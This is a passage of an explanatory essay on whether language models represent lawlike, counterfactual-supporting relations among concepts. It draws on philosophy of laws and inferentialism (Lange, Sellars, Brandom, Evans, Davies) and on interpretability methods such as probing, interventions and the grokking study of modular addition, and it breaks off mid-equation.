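# Do language models represent lawlike relations among concepts, and how could interpretability tell?

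## What is a lawlike relation among concepts?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside such programs. One of its open questions is whether a language model represents only facts about particular things, or also relations among concepts that would still hold if those things were different. Philosophers call such relations lawlike, and they were debating what makes a relation lawlike long before language models existed.

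### Copper and coins

Suppose two sentences of the same grammatical form are both true: "All copper melts at 1,084 °C" (at ordinary pressure) and "All the coins in my pocket are copper". From the first, we can infer that a silver coin on the table would have melted at 1,084 °C had it been copper, even though that copper coin never existed. We can't infer from the second that the silver coin would be copper if someone dropped it into the pocket, because the coin would stay silver and the sentence would become false.

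A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. A relation between concepts is lawlike if it supports counterfactuals about cases that have not occurred, as the relation between being copper and melting at a certain temperature does. Philosophers call the pocket sentence an accidental generalisation because it only happens to be true.

The difference between laws and accidental generalisations is hard to state, and it isn't simply that laws apply everywhere while accidents concern a particular place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two generalisations that cover the whole universe, that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are too. The uranium generalisation is arguably a law, because uranium's critical mass guarantees that no sphere that large will ever exist, whereas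 nothing prevents a gold sphere of that size except a lack of gold. Galileo's law of free fall refers specifically to Earth but still seems to be a law.

Accidental generalisations support some counterfactuals too. Robert Brandom gives the example of a pocket in which every coin is copper: if someone drew a coin from it at random, that coin would be copper. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, has a similar case about a tree on which all fifty pears happen to be ripe. If the tree had borne one more pear, that pear would have been ripe too, since it would have had the same weather. But if the spring had been cooler, the generalisation might well have been false.

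The relevant feature of an inference is its range of counterfactual robustness, meaning the set of changed circumstances under which it would still be good. The inference from "this coin is in my pocket" to "this coin is copper" is still good if I draw the coins in a different order or walk to another room, but it fails if someone adds a coin made of another metal. The inference from "this is copper" to "this melts at 1,084 °C" is still good whether or not the copper is in my pocket, and whether it is a coin or a wire, but it fails under enormous pressure.

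Lange argues against the view, at least in its simplest form, that a law is just a generalisation that holds under a wider range of suppositions. Suppose that all the electrical wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires on the table would have been useless. This assumes that they would still have been copper. The accidental generalisation therefore holds under a supposition where the law that copper conducts electricity fails, so the accident's range is not part of the law's range.

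Lange's own proposal distinguishes laws from accidents by the stability of whole sets of truths. In the version in *Laws, Scientific* (Lange 2005), a set is stable if it includes all the logical consequences of its members but not every truth, and if every member would still have been true under any supposition logically consistent with the whole set. On this view laws differ from accidents in kind, because the laws of nature together form a stable set, while even very reliable accidents belong to none. For example, a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on how far down the driver presses the pedal, and this relation supports plenty of counterfactuals about other pedal positions. But a change to the engine is logically consistent with the relation and would destroy it, so the relation belongs to no stable set.

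*Laws, Scientific* also reports that other philosophers think it is a mistake to draw a sharp line between laws and other facts. They think there are only facts, each of which would still hold under its own range of suppositions. The dispute is unresolved. The graded view is more useful for studying language models, because an experimenter can test only a finite number of changed circumstances, which isn't enough to show that a relation holds under every supposition consistent with the laws.

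### Lawlike relations outside physics

Everyday conditionals can support counterfactuals even when they are not laws of physics and have exceptions. Consider "If I strike this match, it will light" and "If a hungry lioness is near an antelope, the antelope is in danger." The match would also have lit if I had struck it on another day or in another kitchen, and a zebra in the antelope's place would also have been in danger.

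Both inferences also have defeaters, which are added facts that make an otherwise good inference fail. The match will not light if it is wet or the room has no oxygen. The antelope is safe if a vet has just sedated the lioness. A further fact can cancel a defeater, as when the match got wet but has been drying on the stove since morning. Philosophers call inferences like these material inferences. They are good because of what the words mean or what the world is like, so their logical form alone is not enough to tell that they are good.

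Nobody can list all the defeaters of such an inference, so it is unclear what the "law" means, since "a struck match lights unless it doesn't" is empty. *Laws, Scientific* discusses this puzzle for Gresham's law in economics, according to which people hoard sound money and spend the money they trust less. The law does not apply if a catastrophe wipes out the society, or if its members believe that hoarding the sounder currency causes illness. Few economists have considered the second exception, but anyone who understands the law immediately sees that it is one. Lange concludes that part of understanding such a law is being able to recognise disturbing factors without having read a complete list of them. This demanding standard also applies to machines. A system that had stored a thousand known exceptions to Gresham's law would not meet it if a new exception left its answers unchanged.

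What counts as lawlike can also depend on the purpose. The human aorta carries all the body's oxygenated blood from the heart to the rest of the circulation. A doctor may reason that a patient shot through the aorta would have died even if the ambulance had come sooner, thereby treating the fact about aortas as a law. People might have evolved a different circulatory system, but that possibility is irrelevant to medicine. *Laws, Scientific* therefore allows that the same fact may be a law of human physiology but an accident of physics.

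In all these examples, the relation holds between concepts (match, striking, lighting), so it also covers matches that nobody will ever make. Some philosophers go further and hold that one cannot have the concepts without the relations. In *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them*, Sellars (1948) distinguished descriptive words by their roles in a set of implications that are true in every world the language can describe.

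### The inside of a language model

Looking for such relations inside a language model requires knowing roughly how the model works. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti, 2025) describes the steps. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer revises the vectors it receives, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and passes them on. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

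An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Lei and Cooper (*The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, 2025) collected activations from Llama, a family of openly available language models, using prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is". They took the activation at the last token, where information from the whole prompt comes together. The largest model they used has 80 layers, and each of its activations is a list of about 8,000 numbers.

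A list of 8,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 8,000 dimensions, and much of interpretability is geometry in that space, called activation space. If the points for hydrogen, helium, lithium and so on lay in order along a straight line, researchers would call that line a direction for atomic number. A direction is a line through activation space along which a quantity or concept appears to vary.

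One way to find directions is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the activations. The usual kind is linear. For an activation **h**, it computes

ŷ = **w** · **h** + *b*

where ŷ is the predicted quantity, say the atomic number, **w** is a list of weights as long as **h**, and *b* is a constant. The researcher fits **w** and *b* on some of the activations and checks the predictions on others; **w** then gives the direction. Probes can also sort activations into categories. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for instance, probes recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector. If a probe succeeds, the quantity is decodable. A good deal turns out to be decodable from language models: *Revealing economic facts* (2025) mentions earlier work in which a linear probe on Llama 2 recovered the locations of landmarks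 and the release years of artworks.

Lei and Cooper found that they could decode atomic number and other properties of the elements well from the middle layers, long before the model produces the answer in words. They also found something closer to a relation between concepts. In the early and middle layers, a probe could recover an element's group (its column in the periodic table) about equally well whether the prompt asked for the group or only the atomic number. In the late layers, the group became harder to recover from the atomic-number prompts.

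In an intervention, unlike in probing, the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and observes the effect on the output. Lei and Cooper assigned each of 50 elements a position on a spiral, with the atomic number *r* as the height and the group *g* as the angle, θ = 2π*g*/18, so that the coordinates were (cos θ, sin θ, *r*). They then used the spiral and the activations of the *other* elements to predict a given element's activation. They replaced the real activation at layer 20 with this prediction and let the model complete a sentence about the element's atomic number. More than 70% of the answers were within 2 of the correct number. The method worked poorly when they shuffled the atomic numbers before building the spiral.

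This is reasonable evidence that the model's answers depend on where the activation lies (that the quantity is "causally used"), but weaker evidence that the model represents a law. An answer that is off by 2 names a different element, and a model that only stores a list of fifty elements in a helpful order might respond to the intervention in much the same way as one that represents why the periodic table is periodic.

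### Three senses of "explicit representation"

People who disagree about whether a language model explicitly represents the fact that copper melts at 1,084 °C often mean different things by the question. A model could give the right melting point for a copper pan, wire or statue, and for a coin if it had been made of copper.

The model may have a stated rule, meaning that it can put the rule into words when asked. It may have a tacit rule, meaning that a single mechanism inside the network, such as one link from copper to its melting point, produces all four answers. The network could have a tacit rule whether or not it can state it. Or there may be no such mechanism. Each answer might be produced separately, from a different piece of training text, and only an observer who compared the answers would see the rule.

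The distinction is adapted from one by the philosopher Davies, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies to language models. In Davies's strongest kind of knowledge of a rule, the rule is written down in the system, as in a database, and the system consults it when turning input into output. In the weakest kind, the system merely conforms to the rule. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. According to *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, neural networks cannot have the strongest kind, because their individual weights do not correspond one-to-one to rules.

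Being able to state a rule is not quite the same as Davies's strongest kind, since a program may print a rule on request and use it nowhere else. There is an exception when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do, because what it writes becomes part of its input. Ehrenhofer and colleagues say this is why prompting a model to reason in steps works, since the steps are context that makes useful next tokens more probable. A model that writes "copper melts at 1,084 °C" and then answers the question about the coin is computing from a text that contains the rule, which comes close to consulting a database even if the weights contain no such rule.

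People, too, can represent a law in one of the three senses but not another. A pupil can recite Ohm's law and get every circuit wrong, and a child who has never heard of a plural rule can form the plural of a made-up word. A model's answers alone often don't show which sense applies. Ehrenhofer and colleagues asked small open models for the melting temperature of each chemical element. The larger models got more of them right, and one with 3 billion parameters (numbers set during training) already reproduced many correct values. But all of them gave a melting temperature for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure, however cold it gets. The models may have had a general rule that elements have melting points and applied it where it doesn't hold, or they may only have picked up from the prompt that a number comes next. Ehrenhofer and colleagues remark that a suitable prompt, such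 as one that allows for "no value", can reduce these errors, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Those were small models from 2024 and 2025, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The leading models of late 2026 can state the melting point of copper, Newton's laws and Gresham's law, along with the usual exceptions, and we can establish that without looking inside the network. Whether they represent laws in the tacit sense is still open. We don't know whether one mechanism produces the many answers that fit a law, whether that mechanism also produces the model's statement of the law, or how far the answers still fit the law when circumstances change.

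## Can anyone describe facts without grasping laws?

Anyone who accepts that copper melts at 1,084 °C also accepts something about copper coins that will never be made. The remark that a coin is brown seems to be only about how that coin is, and a person could apparently understand it with no idea of how the coin would behave in other circumstances. If so, people learn to describe facts first, and some of them later notice patterns and call a few of the patterns laws.

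David Hume gave this picture its classic defence in the eighteenth century. He held that every idea comes from an impression, roughly an experience. Someone watching billiards sees one ball roll up to another and the second roll away, but never sees that the second ball *had* to move. Watching more games adds only a habit of expecting it to move. So Hume is puzzled by what we mean when we say that something must happen, but not when we say that it does happen. W. V. Quine kept that division in the twentieth century. The notation he recommended for science contains predicates, variables and logical words such as "not" and "all", but no "must" and no "would have". Whether a predicate in this notation applies to something depends only on how things are, not on what would happen if they were different. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Robert Brandom calls such predicates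 modally insulated and denies that there are any.

The view that no one can describe facts without grasping laws goes back to Immanuel Kant. If I look over a house, I see the roof and then the door. If I watch a ship drift downstream, I see it by the bridge and then by the mill. In both cases one impression follows another, but only the ship has changed. Kant argued that to take the ship's movement as a change in the ship, I must think that some cause makes the order of its positions necessary. A person with no grasp of causes could not distinguish seeing a change from merely looking somewhere else, and so could not describe the billiard shot. Kant used the term "categories" for concepts like cause, which anyone must already have to apply ordinary concepts. Brandom (2026), in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, names this as one of two Kantian ideas that Sellars developed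 in his own way.

### Sellars's family of worlds

Sellars moved the argument from experience to language. His 1948 paper starts from the philosopher C. I. Lewis's observation that "all φ are ψ" can mean either that every existing φ is also ψ or that every *thinkable* φ must be ψ. Lewis added that the second holds only if being ψ follows logically from being φ. The generalisation about copper's melting point fits neither meaning. It covers more than the copper that happens to exist, but copper's melting at 200 °C would not be a logical contradiction.

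Sellars gave each language its own family of possible worlds, *W*. A generalisation "for every *x*, if φ*x* then ψ*x*" is accidental if it is true of the actual world but false of some other world in *W*, and it is a law if it is true of every world in *W*. Such laws are not truths of logic, because logic alone would allow worlds outside *W*. But they matter to meaning because, for Sellars, each basic predicate's role in these laws distinguishes it from all the others.

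Suppose a toy language has two predicates, "flash" and "bang", and each of its worlds lasts for four moments, with either a flash or a bang at each moment. If anything can follow anything, there are 2⁴ = 16 worlds. Swapping the two words throughout gives the same 16 worlds, so the set of worlds doesn't distinguish "flash" from "bang". If we add a law that after a flash the next moment is always a bang, only eight worlds remain. The two predicates now have different roles, and swapping them would give a different set of eight worlds, because four bangs in a row are possible and four flashes are not.

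People tell flashes from bangs by looking and listening. This is compatible with Sellars's condition, which is about the formal description of a language and leaves open how speakers pick things out. But a trainer can also teach a parrot to make one sound at flashes and another at bangs, and few people would think the parrot was saying anything about them. On the view that Brandom and Sellars share, the parrot only labels things, because it accepts nothing that follows from the label.

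I think a harder problem comes from suppositions that break a law. Lange's argument about the wires on the table relied on the supposition that copper had been an insulator, and it was easy to follow. Yet if it is a law that copper conducts, no world in the family contains insulating copper. A defender of Sellars can say that anyone who makes this supposition has briefly switched to a neighbouring language in which "copper" means something slightly different. Sellars seems to have accepted this consequence. Salis (2015), in *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism*, quotes him as writing "same universals, same laws, different universals, different laws", where a universal is a property that many things can share. On this view, two chemists who disagree about a law of copper may be talking past each other.

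### Brandom's argument

Brandom turned Sellars's idea into a claim about what speakers must be able to do, and named it the Kant-Sellars thesis about modality. The thesis is that anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words like "green" or "rigid" already has a practical grasp of the relations expressed by modal words such as "must", "possible" and "would have". Brandom argues for it in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), the published version of his John Locke Lectures.

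He starts from inference. Unlike the parrot, a person who calls something red is ready to treat some inferences as good, for instance from "it is red" to "it is coloured" and to "it is not green". Most inferences people rely on are material inferences, like those about the match and the lioness.

The next premise is that material inferences have defeaters. In ordinary formal logic, a valid inference stays valid whatever one adds to its premises. If a conclusion *A* follows from a set of premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further premise *B*:

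if Γ ⊢ *A*, then Γ, *B* ⊢ *A*

Material inferences lack this property, which logicians call monotonicity. In one of Brandom's examples, a dry, well-made match will light if I strike it, but not if it's in a very strong electromagnetic field. If the match is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such fields, it will light, but not if someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room. Each new fact reverses the answer, so a speaker can't master the inference by memorising a list of exceptions, any more than an economist can master Gresham's law that way.

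Brandom concludes from this that a speaker who treats an inference as good must treat some circumstances as relevant to it and others as irrelevant. A hungry lioness near an antelope would still chase it if today were Tuesday, or if a beetle on a distant tree climbed a little higher, but not if her heart stopped. Someone who agreed that the antelope was in danger, but had no idea which of these facts could make a difference, would not have understood what they were agreeing to.

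Brandom answers the objection that speakers just reason from the facts that come up and never think about the rest, such as the beetles. His argument is about how people update their beliefs. They acquire new beliefs all the time, if only by opening their eyes. Any new belief might defeat something they already accept, and whether it does depends on what else they believe. The electromagnetic field, for example, matters only without the cage. People can't check every combination, because thirty circumstances, each present or absent, combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. They can't disregard everything new either, because a person who held on to every conclusion whatever they learned would not be treating anything as a reason for or against those conclusions.

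So when people consider an inference, they have to ignore almost all new information but not the few facts that would defeat it. Brandom argues that they can do this only if they already associate the inference with a range of counterfactual robustness, meaning the circumstances in which it would still hold, many of which will never arise. Modal words such as "would" let them say what they were already doing, for example that the lioness would still give chase if it were Tuesday but not if her heart stopped.

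### How much a speaker has to know

The argument does not require speakers to sort circumstances correctly in every case. Someone who believes that matches never light on Fridays is wrong about matches, but still distinguishes circumstances that matter from circumstances that don't. A person who sorted nearly all circumstances wrongly would be harder to classify, and the argument supplies no threshold for how many errors are too many.

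Speakers also don't need modal words. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brandom allows for a language in which people describe things but have no word for "must" or "would". They can show that they accept an inference by reasoning in accordance with it. They don't need to know any science either. In notes for a seminar, Brandom calls laws of nature "a very rare form" of the robustness he has in mind. More typical cases are that a lightly sleeping lion would wake if moderately disturbed, and that a red patch would look brown under green light. If the argument works, describing facts requires grasping some lawlike relations, but they need not include any law of physics.

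Finally, the argument is about an ability, and a speaker could have that ability because of a tacit rule about fire or because of thousands of separate dispositions. The Kant-Sellars thesis is compatible with both explanations, so deciding between them requires further tests.

### Learning a fact and supposing it

Learning that something is true can lead to a different conclusion than supposing, counterfactually, that it were true. Suppose I am certain that every coin in my pocket is copper, and I then learn that a silvery coin is one of them. I would conclude that it is copper with a silver coating. But if the silver coin on the table *were* in my pocket, it would still be silver. The philosopher Ernest Adams made the same point with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, while "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone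 else would have" implies a conspiracy.

To update well, a person needs to know what to believe on learning that something is so. The argument from updating directly supports only the need for this knowledge. Brandom's conclusion also requires a different kind of knowledge, of what would have happened if something had been so.

The natural way to repair the argument is to bring in action. Someone deciding whether to strike a match in a room that smells of gas has to consider what would happen if they struck it and what would happen if they didn't, although only one of these will happen. Creatures that act on their descriptions need counterfactuals, or something very like them. The repaired argument seems good to me, but it applies only to speakers who also act, and some things produce sentences without acting.

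### Do modal words have a special status?

Brandom also concludes that everyone who can talk at all already has what it takes to use modal words like "must", which he thinks undermines empiricists' long-standing suspicion that such words are obscure. He calls a vocabulary universal LX if it meets two conditions. A practice that every speaker must engage in has to be enough, in principle, for learning to use the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has to make that same practice explicit. For modal words, the practice is counterfactually robust inference, which means drawing inferences while distinguishing the circumstances in which they would fail.

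Samuels and Scharp (2017), in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, argue that modal words can't meet both conditions. Using the word "must" requires the ability to assert things, which skill in inferring does not by itself include. Brandom would reply that asserting and inferring are inseparable. But then modal words would have to make both explicit, and they don't make asserting explicit, because "must" can occur in a question or a supposition as easily as in an assertion. Making asserting explicit would require something like the sign that the logician Gottlob Frege put in front of the sentences he asserted.

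I think Brandom's best reply is that a word can make one aspect of a practice explicit without expressing all of it. Every speaker asserts and infers, those two abilities are together enough to learn modal words, and modal words express how the inferring depends on circumstances. This reply keeps most of what he wanted, although he would have to loosen his definition. It does not answer another complaint by Samuels and Scharp, that his project requires words that *describe* a practice. "Must" does not describe people's inferring, just as "not" does not describe their treating two claims as incompatible.

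The objection does not apply to the more basic claim. Samuels and Scharp say they do not deny that modal notions are in some way implicit in ordinary description. Every speaker could need the ability to tell relevant circumstances from irrelevant ones, even if the words for talking about that ability had no special status.

### Price's Humean doubts

Huw Price commented on Brandom's lecture about modality when Brandom repeated it in Prague in 2007, and published his doubts as *Will There Be Blood?* (2008). Price shares Brandom's aim of explaining modal talk by what people do with it, but thinks Brandom should have used the explanation against metaphysics. In a passage quoted in Auerbach's *Huw Price on Robert Brandom*, Price sides with Hume and calls modality "the soft underbelly of contemporary metaphysics". If we can explain why people say "must" by the inferences they endorse, it's not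 obvious why we should also believe in necessities in the world.

A Humean of this kind can accept nearly all of the argument from updating, including that people distinguish the lioness's heart from the beetle. The Humean will say that this is a habit of expectation, more elaborate than the one Hume described but of the same kind, and that "must" expresses the habit.

Brandom replies by separating what people do when they make a modal claim from what they say. Someone who says that heating copper to 1,084 °C makes it melt is endorsing an inference, but is talking about copper. Brandom agrees that nobody could understand what a law is without understanding what it is to infer one thing from another, but he denies that laws depend on anyone actually inferring anything. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this with the word "pleasant". A pleasant thing is the kind of thing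 that gives people pleasure, so nobody can understand the word without the idea of human pleasure, but a thing could be pleasant in that sense even if people had never existed.

Price and Brandom disagree about whether the world contains laws, but they could both be right that speakers need to distinguish circumstances that would defeat an inference from those that would not. An experiment might show whether a speaker, human or artificial, habitually makes this distinction, but it would not settle their dispute about laws.

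### Which inferences fix a word's meaning?

Brandom and Sellars are inferentialists, who hold that a word's meaning is its role in inferences. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked which inferences determine the meaning. If nobody can say, all of them seem to count, and then two people who disagree about anything to do with copper mean different things by "copper". According to Salis, it would follow that a child could not learn one word without learning the rest, that a person's words would change meaning whenever she changed her mind, and that it would be a mystery how people communicate.

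The traditional solution is to count only inferences that are good because of meaning alone, such as from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried". But Quine argued that there is no principled way to separate truths that depend only on meaning from those that depend on the world, and neither Brandom nor his two critics want to rely on that distinction.

Sellars suggested instead that the inferences that fix meaning are the ones that support counterfactuals. The inference from "this is copper" to "this melts at 1,084 °C" is therefore part of what "copper" means, unlike the inference from "this is in my pocket" to "this is copper". Brandom considers this a direct answer to Quine's challenge. People already distinguish the two kinds of inference in ordinary talk, and doing so does not make laws immune to evidence. A chemist still has to melt some copper to find out what the law is, and thereby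 learns about both copper and the concept of copper.

It is hard to draw a sharp line with this criterion. Salis points out that it doesn't match the line around laws of nature. If Barack Obama were a bachelor, he would be unmarried, but no law of nature makes it so. Brandom also concedes that every claim supports some counterfactuals, even the one about the coins in the pocket. If robustness comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much of it an inference needs to fix meaning, and I don't know of a good way to do that. Brandom has called Sellars's approach viable without adopting it.

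Salis defends the weaker claim that, even if we can't say which inferences fix meaning, we can rule out those that fail as the pocket inference does. For example, if all the T-shirts in my wardrobe happen to be red, that is not part of the meaning of "red". Removing every inference of this sort leaves a smaller set, so people can disagree about my wardrobe and still mean the same thing by "red". Salis admits that this is not a direct argument for Sellars's criterion, and relies partly on challenging opponents to find a counterexample.

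He also distinguishes a minimum grasp of a concept, which takes only a few inferences, from an expert's full grasp. Similarly, Brandom says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. This distinction removes much of the worry about communication. For example, Brandom gives the melting point of copper as 1,083.4 °C in one place and 1,084 °C in another, but he is still talking about the same metal.

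I think Fodor and Lepore's challenge is serious for a theory of meaning but much less serious for the Kant-Sellars thesis. The thesis requires a speaker to distinguish the circumstances that would defeat an inference from those that wouldn't, but not to know whether the inference is part of the meaning of its words.

### Language models as inferentialist speakers

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory of meaning to language models. Programmers wrote rules of logic into older AI systems, whereas a language model learns to make inferences by training on text. Arai and Tsugawa argue that its inferences are therefore material. The model learns to go directly from "it is an apple" to "it is a fruit", without first adding the premise that all apples are fruit. Sellars thought that people reason this way too.

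Arai and Tsugawa also turn Fodor and Lepore's challenge into an argument for Quine's and Brandom's view that there is no sharp distinction between sentences that are true by meaning and claims about the world. A model is trained on both "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous". Nothing in the text marks which kind of sentence each one is, and the model learns from both in the same way.

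This is a fair point about training data, but it doesn't establish the Kant-Sellars thesis. Sellars needed a difference between copper's melting point and the contents of a pocket, though not between truths of meaning and truths about the world. If a model learns both the melting point and the pocket's contents as patterns in text, we still need a reason to think that it treats them differently. Its training text may give us one, since people write a great deal about what would have happened and what would make no difference, and a model that predicts such text well has to pick up on the distinction somehow. The difference between learning that something is true and supposing it also matters here. Predicting the next word is a kind of updating on the words so far, so a model could respond properly to "the match got wet" and still handle "if the match had been wet" badly. How well models do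 at such reasoning is an empirical question.

One objection to treating models as inferentialist speakers is that they lack perception. Brandom's inferentialism includes moves from perception to language, such as seeing something red and saying that it is red. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model trained only on text can't make such moves. It fits hyper-inferentialism, a more extreme version that Brandom rejects, on which meaning consists entirely of inference among sentences. Such a model is the opposite of the parrot, which labels things but accepts no inferences. Arai and Tsugawa reply that models that also process images could fit Brandom's version. Many current models do process images, which weakens the objection, although processing an uploaded picture still falls short of looking around.

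A more fundamental objection draws on Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. Speakers owe reasons to anyone who challenges their claim, and if it conflicts with their other commitments, they have to give up one or the other. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that language models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour alone can't show otherwise. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also uses Brandom to argue that the debate about whether a model's words refer to anything overlooks commitment and accountability, because a model could refer to the right thing and still produce false or unstable statements about it.

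Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce the kind people preferred. This makes some answers better than others in one sense. But the raters apply the standard, and learning to meet it does not oblige the model to explain its earlier answers to anyone. Belshaw attributes a position between the two to Pete Wolfendale and sums it up in his title, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it."*

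If the commitment objection is right, we can't argue that models must grasp lawlike relations because they describe things and describing requires that grasp. The Kant-Sellars thesis is about genuine describers, and someone who thinks models only simulate assertion will deny that they describe anything. But distinguishing the circumstances that would defeat an inference doesn't obviously require commitment. A system could change its prediction about the match when the text mentions water, and keep it when the text mentions a beetle, without being answerable to anyone. An experimenter can test for that without first settling whether the system asserts anything.

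## How does a stored rule differ from a stored list of facts?

Someone who can tell which circumstances would defeat an inference may be relying on one rule or on thousands of separate habits. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a small version of this problem in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), where two speakers say exactly the same things for different reasons. The ways of telling the two speakers apart also apply to neural networks.

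### A language with 100 sentences

Evans's language has ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

One speaker of this language has a list of 100 entries, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has an entry for each name, an entry for each predicate, and the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate fits the person named. Both speakers understand all 100 sentences and give the same answer to any question about them. The language has no other sentences, so further questions can't tell the two speakers apart.

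Evans thought the speakers still differ in what causes their answers. According to Wright (1986) in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Evans credited the first speaker with 100 separate internal states and the second with 20, one for each word. Two of the second speaker's states help cause her response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause her responses to ten sentences. A complete account of her brain would show this, but Evans also described evidence that doesn't require such an account.

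### Learning, losing and revising

Suppose both speakers are still learning and have heard only ten sentences, which together use every name and every predicate once. A speaker who has learned the meanings of the individual words can now understand the other 90 sentences, while a speaker who stores whole sentences has to hear each of those 90 to understand it.

The speakers also forget differently. If illness destroys the entry for *a*, the second speaker loses all ten sentences about John. If it also destroys the entry for *F*, she loses nineteen in total, because *Fa* uses both entries. The first speaker can lose any sentence and keep the rest. If he lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is roughly one in a trillion.

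Such a pattern of loss can also occur without separate word entries, as an example from Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, shows. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he imagined a speaker who stores the list of 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. If the supply to the row of sentences about John fails, the speaker loses all ten. He never had an entry for *a*, because the supply only maintained the cells and carried no information about John.

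Davies therefore added a test of what changes together. Suppose the speakers learn that *F* really means "is tall". A speaker with an entry for *F* changes her understanding of ten sentences by making one correction, while a speaker with a list has to correct ten entries. Changing the amount of a nutrient won't make those corrections for him.

Two speakers who both use rules can also differ in how much they must revise when the language changes. Suppose one has a single rule for combining words, while the other has a combining instruction in each of her ten predicate entries. If the community starts using these sentences to report how things were yesterday, the first speaker needs to change only her one rule, but the second needs to change all ten entries.

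*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that the revision test could have counterexamples too. For instance, a device might detect a correction to one entry in the list and make the matching correction to nine others. But this device would have to register which word the ten sentences share and what the new meaning contributes to each. It would then serve the same function as an entry for that word, so it's no longer obvious that the speaker has only a list.

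Wright objected instead that the items in the second speaker's description could not simply describe dispositions. The description contains 21 items (ten names, ten predicates and the combining rule), but Evans gave her only 20 states. The rule has no state of its own because, on Evans's account, understanding *F* already includes being disposed to respond correctly when *F* occurs with a name. Wright reasoned that if the items only described dispositions, the rule would be redundant, yet no sentence has a meaning without it.

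Wright preferred to start with the information a system would need. To understand how pigeons find their way home, we could first write a program that gets a device home, then ask how a pigeon's body carries out that program. He saw no reason why each item in the program should correspond to exactly one state of the pigeon. Likewise, a rule in a network may depend on many components that also do other things.

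### Looking for a common cause

In 1990 Davies restated the idea in terms of causes. When several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern if one component of the system is involved in producing all of those outputs. A model would meet this condition if a single link were involved in producing its answers about copper pans, wires and statues.

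Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He required the inputs to share a physical property that triggers the common mechanism, but a network's activation for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding argues that language models can still have tacit knowledge. She thinks it's enough for inputs with similar meanings to have activations close together, since nearby activations tend to receive similar processing. That makes a common mechanism plausible, but two nearby activations could still have different effects, so establishing that there is one depends on changing something inside the network and seeing which answers change.

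Each of Evans's and Davies's tests has a counterpart in such experiments. To test learning, a researcher leaves some examples out of the training data and checks whether the network gets them right. To test loss, the researcher ablates a component (switches it off or replaces its activation with an average) and records which answers fail together. To test revision, the researcher edits what the network has stored about one thing and checks whether related answers change.

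The learning test is hard to apply to a large language model, because the model's training text may include the supposedly new examples. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that developers often search the training text for exact matches with test questions, which can miss paraphrases. They cite evidence that GPT-4 had been trained on solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces and did much worse on problems that were not in its training data. With a small network, researchers can keep the test examples out of the training data because they choose all of it.

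### A network that learned to add

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. A complete table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and is a larger version of Evans's grid.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the same general type as today's language models, on 30% of this table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split and reports about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

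The network soon got every training sum right and nearly every other sum wrong, as you would expect if it had stored a list. Its accuracy on the unseen sums barely improved over many passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022, but it was unclear what had changed inside the networks.

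Nanda and colleagues worked out the new mechanism from the network's weights. It turns addition into rotation. For a number *a* and a frequency *k*, the network computes

cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency 1, moving from one number to the next is a turn of 1/113 of the circle, and at frequency 14 it is a turn of 14/113. The network does the same for *b* and combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

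cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

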